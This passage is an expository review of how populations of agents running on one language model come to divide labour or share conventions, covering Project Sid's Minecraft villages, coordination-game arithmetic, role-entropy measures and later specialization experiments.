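# Roles and shared conventions in simulated populations of one language model

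## What copies of one model share and how they can come to differ

A language model is a neural network that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to continue a passage piece by piece. Researchers now place many programs that run on one such model in a shared setting, such as a Minecraft world or a repeated game, and watch them interact. In Project Sid, a simulation of Minecraft villages, the programs divided labour by taking up different occupations. In the naming game, where randomly paired players each pick a label and score if the labels match, whole groups settled on the same arbitrary label. Both kinds of outcome recur, and which one comes easily depends on what the programs have in common and what can set them apart.

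### The parts of an agent

An agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly, with a prompt, a memory and a set of possible actions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as the model plus a harness, which is ordinary code wrapped around the model. Each turn, the harness writes a prompt containing the agent's standing instructions, a description of what the agent can currently perceive, some entries from its memory and the actions open to it. The model returns text. The harness reads an action out of that text, carries it out and records the result in the memory.

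The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Van Duijn and colleagues write it as a function f(x) → ŷ, and after training, anything new has to arrive through the input x. An agent's "memory" is usually text that the harness stores and later pastes back into the prompt.

Copies are agents that run on the same model with the same weights (the numbers in the network that training sets), even if their prompts and memories differ. A population is a set of agents that interact, and a one-model population is one in which all the agents are copies. Because copies share weights, two of them can act differently only if the model receives different inputs or if chance affects how it produces its output.

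Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, compare the model to a brain, which makes behaviour possible but does not determine it. They sort the influences on an agent into its intrinsic traits, its environment and the feedback it gets from others. In experiments on copies, the experimenter writes part of the environment, so the influences need to be sorted slightly differently, into the prompt, the model's training and interaction with other agents. When a villager stands guard because its prompt reads "you are a guard", we learn nothing about how roles arise.

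### What copies have in common

Copies of one model have identical weights, so they share the same knowledge, skills, trained values and trained habits. Values here are only regular preferences among outcomes, and habits are regular preferences among equally good options. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) reports an example of such a habit. Agents that could choose any letter of the alphabet as a name overwhelmingly chose "A", before they had interacted with any other agent and although no letter earned a higher reward than another.

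Habits of this kind also appear in open-ended writing. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that a single model repeats itself and that different models resemble one another. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) measured this with cosine similarity, on which texts with the same meaning score close to 1. Repeated answers from one model averaged 0.857, answers from different models 0.750, and answers from different people 0.657. The human answers came from about three authors per prompt, while the single-model answers came from asking one model repeatedly, so the gap between 0.857 and 0.657 partly reflects the difference between one author and several. The relevant comparison for copies is between one model and several models, and the single model gives less variety there too.

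The strength of the effect is disputed. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) repeated one of the original tests on fifteen newer models, collecting fifty metaphors about time from each. One image accounted for 80.5% of the answers, and the rest were spread across many others. The paper also criticized the original work for comparing the models against too weak a baseline.

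### What can still differ

Copies of one model can come to differ by chance. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software draws one of them. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely pieces are drawn. At zero the software always takes the most likely piece, but outputs can still vary. *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026) describes work by the company Thinking Machines in which 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different completions. They differed because the way the server grouped requests for processing slightly changed the arithmetic. With that corrected, all 1,000 completions were identical.

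Copies can word their replies differently and still make the same choice, though. In *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context*, Wang (2026) asked four current models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to choose at random between two equally good states. They gave either the same answer each time or an answer that depended on how the states were labelled. Raising the temperature changed the phrasing of replies but not how often the models chose the costlier option. The reason given in one reply was "I have no random number generator here". Sampling noise will therefore probably do less to push copies into different jobs than one might expect.

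The remaining source of difference is the input. Copies can be in different places, have different memories, have met different partners, or have different assigned prompts that specify a name, a personality or a job. Small differences may be enough to change how copies behave. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that a comma in a prompt, or a different random seed, sometimes determines whether a method works at all.

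Wang also shows that copies can act differently almost entirely because of where they are. Twelve agents, six going each way, moved around a ring-shaped track with three lanes. They had no memory, could not send messages, and all received the same instructions. Two agents that met head-on could pass only if they moved differently. In most encounters the two had slightly different surroundings, for instance because only one of them could see a third agent. In these cases, pairs running on Claude Opus 5.5 got past each other within the round about half the time, and pairs on GPT-6.2 Astra about a fifth of the time. When a blocked agent faced exactly the same situation again, the Claude agents changed their answer about half the time and the GPT agents about one time in twenty. The effect of a given difference in surroundings evidently depends on the model.

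### Two kinds of coordination problem

Whether copies should act alike depends on the problem they face. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis studied coordination problems, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose and more than one combination of choices would work. Some of these problems require people to make the same choice, as when two people want to meet and don't care where, while others require different choices, as when campers looking for firewood don't care which way they walk as long as no two of them search the same ground.

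The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) summarises Lewis's view of a convention as "an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem". His full definition requires that everyone conforms to the pattern and expects everyone else to. They must also have roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. Each must prefer general conformity provided that almost all the others conform, and would feel the same about some rival pattern if that one prevailed. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Read strictly, the last condition rules out the naming game of Ashery and colleagues, whose prompts never mention a wider population. Several philosophers have attacked this condition, and experimenters use a looser definition, in which a convention is an arbitrary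 pattern of behaviour that members follow because the others do.

The philosophical note *Convention for One* (2026) names the two kinds of problem. In a correlative coordination game, players earn a payoff for taking the same action, as drivers do when they keep to one side of the road. In a complementary coordination game, they earn it for taking different actions, as dancers do when one steps forward and the other back, or as workers do when they divide up jobs. Conventions like those the naming game produces solve correlative problems, while complementary problems are solved by specialization, in which agents take up different roles and keep them. A role here is a lasting pattern of actions and subgoals (things pursued for the sake of something further) that sets one agent apart from others.

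Lewis thought the contrast between same and different actions "spurious". When a telephone call breaks off, one person must ring back while the other waits. These look like different actions, but if both people follow the rule "ring back if and only if you made the original call", they are doing the same thing under another description. He is right that the two actions can be described as one, and the example shows how one rule in one set of weights can lead copies of a model to behave in two ways. The rule works only because the callers already differ in a way that both can recognise. Two campers who set out from the same spot, with nothing to tell them apart, could not use such a rule.

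### Two copies and two options

If two copies of one model each choose once between A and B, given the same input and without communicating, they are at least as likely to match as to differ. Because they have the same weights and input, each picks A with the same probability p, and their random draws are independent. Both pick A with probability p² and both pick B with probability (1−p)², so they match with probability p² + (1−p)². They differ with probability 2p(1−p), which equals ½ − 2(p−½)². The squared term is never negative, so the probability that they differ is at most ½, and it equals ½ only when p = ½.

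| Probability p of picking A | Copies match | Copies differ | Average rounds until they first differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.32 | about 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.18 | about 6 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.02 | about 50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | never |

Any leaning towards A or B helps the copies match but makes it harder for them to divide work. If each copy picks the same option with probability 0.8, about the share of that one favourite metaphor for time, the chance that two copies split is below one third. Splitting up is harder with more agents. If three campers choose at random among three directions, they all go different ways in 22% of cases. With five campers and five directions, the figure is under 4%.

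The bottom row of the table covers copies with the same context and no randomness, which always match. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) illustrates this case with two identical robots that start between two charging bays, each with room for one robot. The robots always choose the same bay.

The formula assumes that both copies pick A with the same probability. If something in the input tells the copies apart, one may pick A with probability p and the other with probability q, and they then choose differently with probability p(1−q) + q(1−p). This probability is 1 when p = 1 and q = 0. The agents need different inputs to exceed the ceiling of one half, because better reasoning from the same input can at most bring them up to it.

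*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on one-shot games of this sort. Each copy was told only that its counterpart ran on the same model. Scores ran from −1 for the worst joint outcome to +1 for the best, with 0 set at a game-theoretic baseline. In the simplest choose-differently game, that baseline is the result of both copies choosing by fair coin toss. Several open-weight models, including three from Google's Gemma family, scored below −0.5 when the copies had to differ but above the baseline when they had to match. This pattern fits the arithmetic for copies that lean strongly toward the same choice.

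Two models that companies host on their own servers were exceptions. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the choose-differently games, and Gemini 3.5 Flash also beat the baseline in nearly every type of game. Two copies with identical inputs and independent draws could not average so high, so something must have distinguished the copies. The experimenters queried them as Player 1 and Player 2. If each copy could see its number, it could follow a rule of the kind Lewis describes, such as "Player 1 takes the first option". This explanation is a guess, because Sinishaw and colleagues do not attribute the scores to the numbering and describe the game as having no player index that could break the tie.

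An agent might instead try to predict what the other copy will do. Experiments in *Theory of Scene* (2026) suggest why this is a weak remedy. Agents that acted only on what they all saw went for the same target. Agents that first modelled their partner did better in the competitive version of one test, but their predictions mostly reproduced their own indecision. In tasks where the agents had to share a target, modelling the partner led them to different ones.

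### Breaking the symmetry and keeping it broken

The two copies specialize only if the split between them lasts. Suppose they play the choose-differently game repeatedly, and each remembers the last round. Both follow the same rule, keeping their option after a success and drawing again after a failure. With p = ½, it takes two rounds on average for one to choose A and the other B. After that they never change. One memory now contains "A worked" and the other "B worked", so the copies no longer receive the same input, and the rule they share keeps them on different options.

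This is symmetry breaking, in which chance starts a move from a state where all options or all agents are alike to one where they are not. Before the split, nothing distinguished the copy that would take A from the other. Symmetry breaking requires a source of difference, without which the copies would never split, and feedback that preserves the split. Without feedback, the copies may still differ in up to half of the rounds, but which copy does what changes from one round to the next, so neither has a role.

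Ashery and colleagues apply the same term to conventions, where a population begins with several equally good names and ends with one. Here the options stop being equal, rather than the agents, as happens in a division of labour.

Feedback can operate without memory. In five of eight runs on Wang's track, each lane ended up carrying traffic in only one direction, which the rules did not set. The inner lane ran anticlockwise in two of those runs and clockwise in three. Once a lane runs one way, an agent in it meets no oncoming traffic and has little reason to leave, so the arrangement persists without relying on the agents' memory. The runs were small, with twelve agents each, and they show that such sorting is possible but not how common it is.

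All the agents on that track had the same instruction, to let everyone travel smoothly, and they ended up travelling in different lanes. It is less clear whether the parties to the broken-off telephone call share an aim. In Lewis's version, neither minds who calls back. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the caller pays, so each would rather the other called. An observer would see the same division of work in both versions, but in the second the parties' interests partly conflict. An aim is what an agent pursues for its own sake. It is similarly unclear whether copies that have become farmers and guards, or buyers and sellers, have different aims or only divide the work of pursuing one they still share.

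## How identical agents took up occupations in Project Sid

The company Altera published *Project Sid* in October 2024. The paper describes simulations of ten to more than a thousand agents in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials, craft tools and build with blocks. In the specialization experiment, thirty agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o started in one village with the same personality and the same goal. Altera left occupations out of their prompts, unlike in its experiment on taxes, where it used prompts such as "You are a builder". Within twenty minutes the agents had divided into farmers, miners, guards and several other occupations.

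### How PIANO brings the neighbours into a decision

Altera named its harness PIANO, short for Parallel Information Aggregation via Neural Orchestration. It has ten modules for jobs such as storing memories, producing speech and carrying out skills in the game. Many of them are calls to a language model with different prompts. Robert Yang, Altera's chief executive, told the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell (2025), in *'Digital humans' in a virtual world*, that the modules are "essentially role-playing different things". For instance, one call plays the planner and another plays someone working out what other people think. A software library translates Minecraft's internal codes into English text for the modules, and the model has already learned from its training what words such as "pickaxe" mean.

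The modules run concurrently, each reading from and writing to a shared record called the Agent State, so an agent can answer a neighbour while a slower module is still planning. However, two modules can contradict each other. *Project Sid* gives the example of Bob, who asks Abby for a pickaxe. Her talking module answers "Sure thing!" while her action module sends her exploring, and Bob tries to mine with a tool he never received.

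In PIANO, a central module called the Cognitive Controller makes each agent's high-level decisions. It receives filtered information from the Agent State and broadcasts its decisions to the other modules, which turn them into speech and movement. Altera controls the filter and so partly determines how much an agent's neighbours affect the agent's decisions. Agents become more sociable if social information always passes through the filter.

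That information comes from the social-awareness module, which interprets what other agents say and do. In its announcement of the project, Altera describes agents that build and keep updating models of other agents' behaviour, views and needs. Altera first tested the module on a small scale, using a character called Lila who sent an agent affectionate messages, then annoyed ones, then affectionate ones again. The agent's summaries of Lila followed these changes, but no longer did when Altera removed the module.

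### Thirty villagers with one goal

In the specialization experiment, Altera ran each version of the village three times, for 20 minutes each time. All thirty agents had the same two traits: "You are independent and prefer to work solo" and "You are expressive and let others know what you are doing." Their memories held the same coordinates for the village centre, a pasture, an oak forest, some farmland and a cave with coal, iron and diamonds. Their shared community goal was to survive together and create an efficient village.

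Roles emerged from a feedback loop in which agents chose subgoals partly in response to what others were doing. Every five to ten seconds, a prompt combined the social-awareness module's summaries of other agents' activities with the community goal, the agent's traits and its current subgoal. The model then generated one sentence, such as "Focus on farming to ensure a stable food supply for the village." *Project Sid* calls these sentences social goals, but they are subgoals because each serves the community goal. The agent used the subgoal to form intentions, which it turned into game actions such as gathering seeds. Its neighbours could see or hear about these actions, which changed their summaries and therefore the prompts for their next subgoals. Each agent chose or confirmed a subgoal between 120 and 240 times in a run.

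Without the summaries, the agents would be thirty copies answering the same question. At the start, little beyond a name distinguishes them. But if the first few happen to choose farming, the next agent's prompt will list several farmers, and that agent may well choose mining, based on the model's knowledge of what a village needs. This sequence is a plausible reconstruction, because *Project Sid* does not trace the agents' first choices.

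The roles that emerged included farmers, miners, engineers, guards, explorers and blacksmiths. They varied from agent to agent, and most agents kept theirs over time. When Altera removed social awareness, both features disappeared. The agents' roles were much alike, and they did not last. (A rerun with one component removed, to find out what that component does, is an ablation.)

Altera also ran villages that differed only in their community goal, which was either to build a military society with advanced technology and strong defences or to create an artistic village with thriving culture. Scouts and strategists appeared only in the military villages, and curators and collectors only in the artistic ones. Each goal had three runs, so a rare role could be missing from one kind of village by chance, but the overall shift in occupations closely matches the wording of the goals.

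An agent could announce one occupation and do something else, so Altera also compared roles with actions. Farmers gathered seeds and prepared land, artists picked flowers, fishers crafted rods and boats, and guards crafted fences. Most actions were largely exclusive to one role. This shows that the agents acted on their roles, but it is not independent evidence of specialization. PIANO feeds the subgoal into the choice of actions, so roles and actions should match if the harness works.

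An action that looks exclusive to one role may also be one that its agents rarely performed. Altera scaled the action counts within each role and again across roles, so that both very common and very rare actions would show up. Suppose that guards craft three fences in total, nobody else crafts any, and all thirty agents spend most of their time chopping wood. After scaling across roles, fence-making looks exclusive to guards, just as it would if they had crafted three thousand. The chart could therefore show sharply separated roles even if the villagers spent most of their time doing the same work.

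### What the prompt asked for

*Project Sid* sets three criteria for specialization. Agents should choose and change their roles autonomously, the roles should emerge through interaction and experience "without explicit direction or constraints", and they should show in behaviour. The published prompt for choosing a subgoal does not fully meet the second. It contains these instructions:

- "You need to find one subgoal aligned with your goal."
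- "You CANNOT BUILD. Do NOT choose to be a builder."
- "Keep the same subgoal unless you don't have one or it's already been accomplished."

The ban on building probably has a practical origin, since the agents lacked vision and were poor at constructing things. But it is worded as if a subgoal were something to *be*, which cues the model to pick an occupation. A ban can also create variety by itself if it removes a favourite. Suppose that 80% of answers would otherwise be "builder", with the remaining 20% divided evenly among five other jobs. If building is ruled out and the other jobs keep their proportions, the villagers spread evenly over those five jobs without knowing anything about one another. Nobody knows whether GPT-4o had such a favourite here. The ban did not work perfectly, because *Project Sid* lists builders among the roles that crafted fences.

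The instruction to keep the same subgoal matters more, because part of the result is that roles last. The subgoal "Focus on farming to ensure a stable food supply" has no obvious end, so an agent that chooses it once and obeys the prompt will keep farming until the run ends. In one of Altera's examples, a farmer's subgoal stays almost word for word the same five times in a row.

If an agent had a 1% chance of changing its subgoal at each call, it would have a 30% chance of still having its first subgoal after 120 calls and a 9% chance after 240. If the chance of changing were 5%, it would have about a 0.2% chance of still having its first subgoal after 120 calls. These numbers overstate the difficulty of keeping a role, because an agent can change its subgoal and stay in the same occupation. Even so, a prompt that makes the model choose a subgoal again every few seconds gives it many chances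 to drift, and the instruction discourages drift each time.

The instruction did not fully determine what the agents did. In another of Altera's examples, an agent moved from farming and breeding animals to gathering wood, stone and iron. It may have judged that the food supply was established, or it may have ignored the instruction.

Repetition can also be a malfunction. *Project Sid* reports that language-model agents often get stuck repeating the same actions, and its list of themes from a later simulation includes an error called "Oak Log Crafting Syndrome". A chart of roles over time would not distinguish an agent content to keep farming from one that was stuck. Altera had mechanisms to counter this. Yang described one to Mitchell that makes an agent "bored" when nothing interesting has happened for a while. It is unclear whether the villagers had this mechanism, but if they did, it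 would have worked against the instruction to carry on.

The prompt does not instruct agents to choose something different from their neighbours. It introduces the summaries with only "Here's what other people are doing" and gives no advice on how to use them. The prompt therefore explains the variety of roles less than it explains their persistence. The trait of preferring to work solo may have contributed to the variety, since an agent that reads about six farmers could decide not to farm. This could only affect agents that knew what the others were doing.

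### What the ablation removed

*Project Sid* does not make clear whether the agents without social awareness also received the instruction to keep their subgoal. If they did, the instruction was not enough to produce lasting roles. If they did not, the ablation removed both social awareness and the instruction, and the missing instruction might explain why their roles did not last.

Indirect evidence suggests that the ablated agents had at least a version of the prompt. Altera determined roles from the agents' self-generated subgoals, even in the ablated villages, so those agents must have been writing subgoals. The simplest way to arrange that would be to keep the prompt and leave the space for the summaries blank. That would fit the result if agents without information about their neighbours tended to choose small tasks, such as mining wood for a shelter, and replaced each one when they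 finished it. This is a guess, because the detail is unpublished.

It is also uncertain how much the ablated agents knew about one another. *Project Sid* says that they could not form profiles of other agents, but in a separate test with fifty agents, those without the social modules still generated summaries of the others. For agents summarised by at least five others, the sentiment in the summaries correlated at 0.62 with how likeable the agent's traits made it, compared with 0.81 when the modules were in place. The removal may have been more thorough in the villages, or the ablated villagers may have kept some impression of their neighbours that did not affect their choice of subgoal.

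Comparing four kinds of village would separate the explanations: villages with both the summaries and the instruction to keep the subgoal, with only the summaries, with only the instruction, and with neither. If roles lasted in villages with only the summaries, interaction would be sustaining them. If roles lasted only where the instruction was present, the prompt would account for much of their persistence. Altera certainly published results for one of these four kinds. Its ablated village had no summaries, but it is unclear whether it had the instruction.

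The loss of variety is easier to interpret. Copies with the same goal, traits and known places tend to make the same choice, as the arithmetic for two copies suggests, and the ablated villagers did. The instruction to keep their subgoal, whether or not they had it, did not require them to resemble one another. The ablation supports the claim that information about others helped the villagers spread over different occupations, but it gives weaker support to the claim that interaction made those occupations last.

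### What role entropy can and cannot measure

The results on roles also depend on how Altera identified them. After each run, Altera used GPT-4o to infer an agent's role from five successive subgoals at a time. The same model had therefore generated the villagers' choices and classified them. Successive sets of five overlapped, so a single stray subgoal might not affect the labels. This smoothing makes roles look steadier than they are, but it cannot explain the difference between the villages if Altera treated the ablated agents' subgoals in the same way.

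The labels were sometimes arbitrary. *Project Sid* acknowledges that one engineer, whose subgoal was to develop advanced farming techniques, could equally have been labelled a farmer. An explorer who collected rare materials for the village museum could have been labelled a curator.

Altera then summarised each village with role entropy, which measures how evenly a population is spread over roles. If pᵢ is the share of agents in role i, the entropy in bits is

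H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A village of thirty farmers scores 0. Thirty agents spread evenly over six roles score 2.585 bits (log₂ 6), and thirty agents with thirty different roles score 4.907 bits. By this measure, the normal village was more diverse than the ablated one.

Specialized agents also keep their roles, but entropy doesn't measure who holds which role. If thirty agents each draw one of six roles at random at every step, each role receives a sixth of the labels over a long run. The entropy is then 2.585 bits, the same as in a village where five agents permanently hold each role, even though none of the agents drawing at random has an occupation. (At any single step it averages about 2.46 bits, because random draws rarely put exactly five agents in each role.)

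A second quantity separates the two cases. The information shared between agent and role, which statisticians call mutual information, is the overall role entropy minus the average entropy of each agent's own roles over time:

I(agent; role) = H(role) − H(role | agent).

The shared information between agent and role measures how much knowing the agent helps in guessing its role. If agents never change roles, each agent's own entropy is 0 and the shared information is the full 2.585 bits. If they draw roles at random, each agent's own entropy is 2.585 bits and the shared information is 0.

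| What the thirty agents do | Role entropy over the whole run (bits) | Information shared between agent and role (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| All farm throughout | 0 | 0 |
| All farm for the first half, then all mine | 1 | 0 |
| Five agents in each of six roles, with no changes | 2.585 | 2.585 |
| The same, but each agent spends a fifth of its time divided equally among the other five roles | 2.585 | 1.399 |
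| Each agent draws one of the six roles at random at every step | 2.585 | 0 |

*Project Sid* does not report this second quantity, but its plots of each agent's role over time supply some of the information missing from the entropy. In the normal village most agents keep one role for long stretches, which rules out random switching, while in the ablated village they do not. The plots don't measure how closely agents kept to their roles, though Altera could have calculated this from the same labels. That calculation would need a comparison with shuffled labels, because in a short record even roles that switch at random share a little information with agent identity by chance.

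Shared information does not correct for inaccurate labels. Suppose thirty agents all grow food, but GPT-4o consistently labels fifteen of them farmers and the other fifteen engineers. Both measures would be 1 bit, even though the agents may differ only in how their subgoals are worded.

Specialization can also be measured without role labels, by comparing the agents' actions. *Socialized Learning and Emergent Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses a role specialization index based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the agents' action distributions. For two agents, this divergence is 0 if they perform the same actions in the same proportions and 1 if they have no actions in common. When both agents are weighted equally, it equals the information shared between agent and action, so it measures for actions what the last column of the table measures for roles. If one agent farms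 90% of the time and mines 10%, and the other does the reverse, the divergence is 0.53.

Measuring specialization by agents' actions can also mislead. In that work, the index was lowest for pairs that could communicate only in text, because the agent that did the building often had to ask for clarification. Its job was still to build, but talking made up more of its actions. An index of this kind could have understated specialization in Altera's villages, where every agent was instructed through a trait to let others know what it was doing.

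### Were the occupations recalled from training?

An obvious objection is that the agents in Altera's village reproduced a picture of village life familiar from the model's training text. That text included descriptions of farmers, miners and guards. Minecraft also has its own computer-controlled villagers with professions such as farmer and fisherman, and players discuss them at length online.

*Project Sid* acknowledges in its limitations section that agents built on models trained on existing human knowledge cannot show institutions such as democracy, money or communication systems arising from nothing. The same reasoning applies to occupations. An experiment with thirty agents that had never encountered the idea of a blacksmith would be a far more demanding test of whether interaction can produce one.

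The inputs Altera gave the agents also narrowed their choice of occupation. Several of the five remembered places suggest a job. Farmland suggests farming, for example, and a cave full of ore suggests mining. The martial goal mentions strong defences, and the artistic goal mentions culture. The range of occupations to choose from could come from these hints and the model's training, without any interaction between agents.

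Recall of training data does less to explain which agent took which job. All thirty agents had the same training, so training alone cannot explain why one farmed while another mined. The ablated villagers also had this training, but they did not spread out across occupations. Some other difference must have led the agents to different jobs, and the best candidate is the information each had about its neighbours.

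This reply does not answer a subtler form of the objection, which is that the model may also have learned from human writing that people in a village with enough farmers look for other work. Information about the neighbours would then lead agents to follow a familiar pattern of dividing labour, and interaction would decide only which agent takes which role. This seems likely to be what happened. If so, interaction still assigned the roles, but the experiment is poor evidence that a division of labour can arise among agents with no prior idea of one.

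In a similar debate about naming games, Barrie and Törnberg objected that models may recognise such a game from their training data and reproduce its known outcome. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defended their own experiment in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They agreed that the concern is important and may hinder certain experiments with many agents, but denied that it rules out studying behaviour that emerges from interaction. Altera's villages are more exposed to the objection than a naming game with equally good labels, because farming is a sensible thing to do in a village that needs food.

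Unfamiliar work would make a better test. Yang told Mitchell that agents can handle invented Minecraft items if the software adds an explanation whenever the item's name appears. An experimenter could therefore build a village around invented materials and needs that have no traditional occupations, and see whether the agents still divided the work.

### Later tests

No independent group appears to have repeated the village experiment, and no published critique appears to address it directly. A broader critique, *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), does fit it well. It audited 576 simulations of societies of language-model agents, and one of its requirements is that prompts should not determine the outcome in advance. Only 27.8% of the studies of collaboration and division of labour that reported enough to judge met this requirement. Language models made these judgements and agreed only moderately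 with human raters, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

The paper's reruns are more persuasive. In an earlier simulation of fake news, the prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. When *The PIMMUR Principles* removed that instruction, the share of agents that believed the false story fell from 56% to 33%. Altera's instruction to keep the same subgoal should be tested in the same way. Project Sid was not among the five experiments the paper reran, so the size of the instruction's effect in the villages is unknown.

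Research on teams that solve mathematics problems suggests that copies of one model do not divide work merely because they interact. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) removed the role descriptions from its agents' prompts but kept the agents, their order and their budget the same. The share of cases in which every agent in a team gave its own final answer in the first cycle of work rose from at most 12% to at least 85% for each of three models. However, the prompt without roles also asked every agent for its current best answer, which encourages them all to do the same job, and complementary jobs are less obvious in a mathematics problem than in a village.

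*Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026) tests whether roles arise under minimal prompts that assign none, but in groups of different models. Because its agents differ from the outset, it cannot show how copies of one model come to differ.

The closest later counterpart to Altera's villages is a Minecraft team of four agents, all running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave the team one objective, to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final monster. The agents' instructions assigned no roles but included the phrase "the players decide how to share the work". Ten minutes in, one agent proposed a division of labour in the chat. Within a minute, another answered with a different plan, and a third replied "Copy that!" One agent then looked for food and beds, one went for diamonds, one smelted iron and made tools,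 and one prepared the portal to the next part of the game.

These agents negotiated openly, whereas Altera's villagers adjusted to summaries of what others were doing. They also worked without any reported instruction to keep a role, although their general instructions did ask them to keep work in progress and next steps in memory, which may have had a similar effect. Faldor and colleagues point out that Gemini 4 Argon knew a great deal about Minecraft from its training, so this run does not resolve the objection about recall. It was also a single run with no ablation.

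The roles were less fixed than those of the farmers and miners in Project Sid. The team took 27 hours to win, and its work changed with each stage of the game. The agent that began by looking for food and beds later destroyed six of the ten crystals that healed the dragon, and at one point three of the four agents were building the same kind of shelter to trap monsters. Faldor and colleagues describe each agent as having settled into a role, which fits some of the four better than others. They recorded all 2,783 programs that the agents wrote before the win, so it should be possible to calculate the mutual information between agent and activity over the whole run.

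## What makes identical agents specialize in other experiments

In Altera's villages, agents took up different occupations when they knew what their neighbours were doing. Other experiments have produced lasting differences between agents through other kinds of feedback, from practice, competition, crowding or an agent's record of its own past.

Feedback can produce a division of labour only if it keeps each agent in its job and makes the agents' jobs different. Some kinds of feedback do only one of these.

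### Practice that improves skill

An agent that gets better at a job by doing it has a reason to keep doing it. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) built this incentive into a simulated village in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*. They wanted to know whether agents would reproduce a pattern that the sociologist Fei Xiaotong described in rural China, where obligation is strongest within the family and weakens towards strangers. Eighteen agents ran on DeepSeek-V3 for thirty rounds. Twelve belonged to two families of six, and the other six had no family. In each round, the agents talked within small communities and proposed ways to share out the work, then each decided how to split its own labour among three goods, A, B and C.

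An agent's output of a good is the share of its labour spent on that good, multiplied by log(1 + skill). That share is then added to its skill in the good. In the version with equal skills, every agent starts with a skill of 2 in each good. One round spent entirely on good A makes an agent's labour on A 26% more productive. After thirty such rounds, its labour on A produces 3.2 times as much as at the start, and 36% more than the labour of an agent that always split its time evenly among the goods.

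Practice keeps an agent in its job but doesn't lead agents to choose different jobs. If all eighteen agents happened to start on A, practice would produce eighteen experts in A. Consumption pushes them into different jobs. Each community pools its goods and shares them out, and an agent's payoff depends on whichever good is scarcest relative to its preferences, so a large surplus of A is useless to an agent that has no B.

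Ji and colleagues' agents differed from the start. Each had random consumption preferences and a random leaning towards strict or lenient moral judgement, and twelve had a family. In a second version, with complementary skills, each group also had a speciality, with a skill of 4 in one good and 1 in the others. The question is therefore how practice and interaction affected these initial differences.

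Ji and colleagues report that division of labour "locked in" at 0.972 with equal skills and, more quickly, at 0.985 with complementary ones, over five runs of each version. The lock-in score is a cosine similarity between two lists of three numbers, which equals 1 when the lists have the same proportions. They define it in two conflicting ways, once as the match between an agent's skills and its consumption preferences, and once as the match between its skills and how it divides its labour. Both definitions average scores calculated for each agent separately, and neither compares one agent with another.

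If the score uses labour, an agent with equal skills that splits its time evenly scores a perfect 1, although it is a complete generalist. If all eighteen agents spent 60% of their labour on A and 20% on each of the other goods for thirty rounds, each would score 0.997 even though they were all doing the same job.

If the score uses preferences, a high value means that agents mostly practised making what they liked to consume. Their preferences differed, so their skills probably did too, but those differences came from the prompts. Agents whose skills stay perfectly equal also score high on this version, about 0.83 on average with preferences drawn as Ji and colleagues drew them. When they ran the village on Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, lock-in ended at 0.833, which they count as stable specialization. The match may be a coincidence, but agents that never specialized would have scored roughly the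 same.

The ablations removed the modules for social reasoning. One rates how other agents' actions feel, another judges their conduct, and a third records how close the agent is to everyone else. Lock-in over the last five rounds was 0.979 without any of the three and 0.971 with all of them. Ji and colleagues conclude that stable specialization is "largely LLM-native", meaning it comes from the language model and does not need their modules. But the stripped-down agents still had their preferences and still gained skill through practice, and either could have produced the same result. None of the ablations held skills fixed, which would have tested the role of practice.

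In Project Sid, removing social awareness made the agents' roles much alike. The contrast with Ji and colleagues' result is weaker than it looks, because Altera's ablation removed information about the neighbours, whereas Ji and colleagues left their agents a factual record of what others had done. The check on other models also has a problem, since the published values for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini agree to three decimals for lock-in, coordination and authority, which separate runs on two models would be unlikely to produce. It seems safer to count them as one result until someone explains the match.

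Removing the modules did change how the agents interacted. The share of work proposals that agents addressed to themselves rose from 56% to 86%, and proposals to members of the other family almost disappeared.

Their finding on authority suggests a different sort of role. They measure an agent's authority by how closely other agents' final choices match the plans it proposed for them. The number of proposals an agent made to others strongly predicted its authority, with a standardized coefficient of 0.82 when agents had equal skills and 0.78 when they had complementary ones. Using more complex language, having accumulated more and being close to others added little. Part of the correlation between proposals and authority is built into the measure, because an agent that proposes nothing to others has zero authority by definition. Ji and colleagues also caution that the correlation does not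 show causation.

Some agents instead changed their own work to suit the community. When skills were equal, they gained no extra authority from this after adjusting for the number of proposals, and when skills were complementary, they gained only a little. Ji and colleagues describe recurring parts in the negotiations, such as "Hawks", who set the agenda, and "Doves", who smooth things over. They illustrate these parts with selected remarks and say that they are not fixed identities. Showing that the parts were roles would require counting who played which part in each round.

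### Competition for niches

Li (2026), in *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations*, explains much more clearly how an accident can grow into a speciality. Li's learners are small statistical programs, not language models. Each chooses among five forecasting methods and keeps a running estimate of how well each method works in different conditions, or "regimes", such as rising, falling, flat and volatile markets.

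All eight learners begin with the same estimates of each method's success. To choose a method, a learner draws a random number for each one from its current estimate and takes the method with the highest draw. This procedure, called Thompson sampling, makes a learner mostly use methods that have worked but occasionally try uncertain ones. All eight then make their forecasts, and only the learner with the best score updates its estimates.

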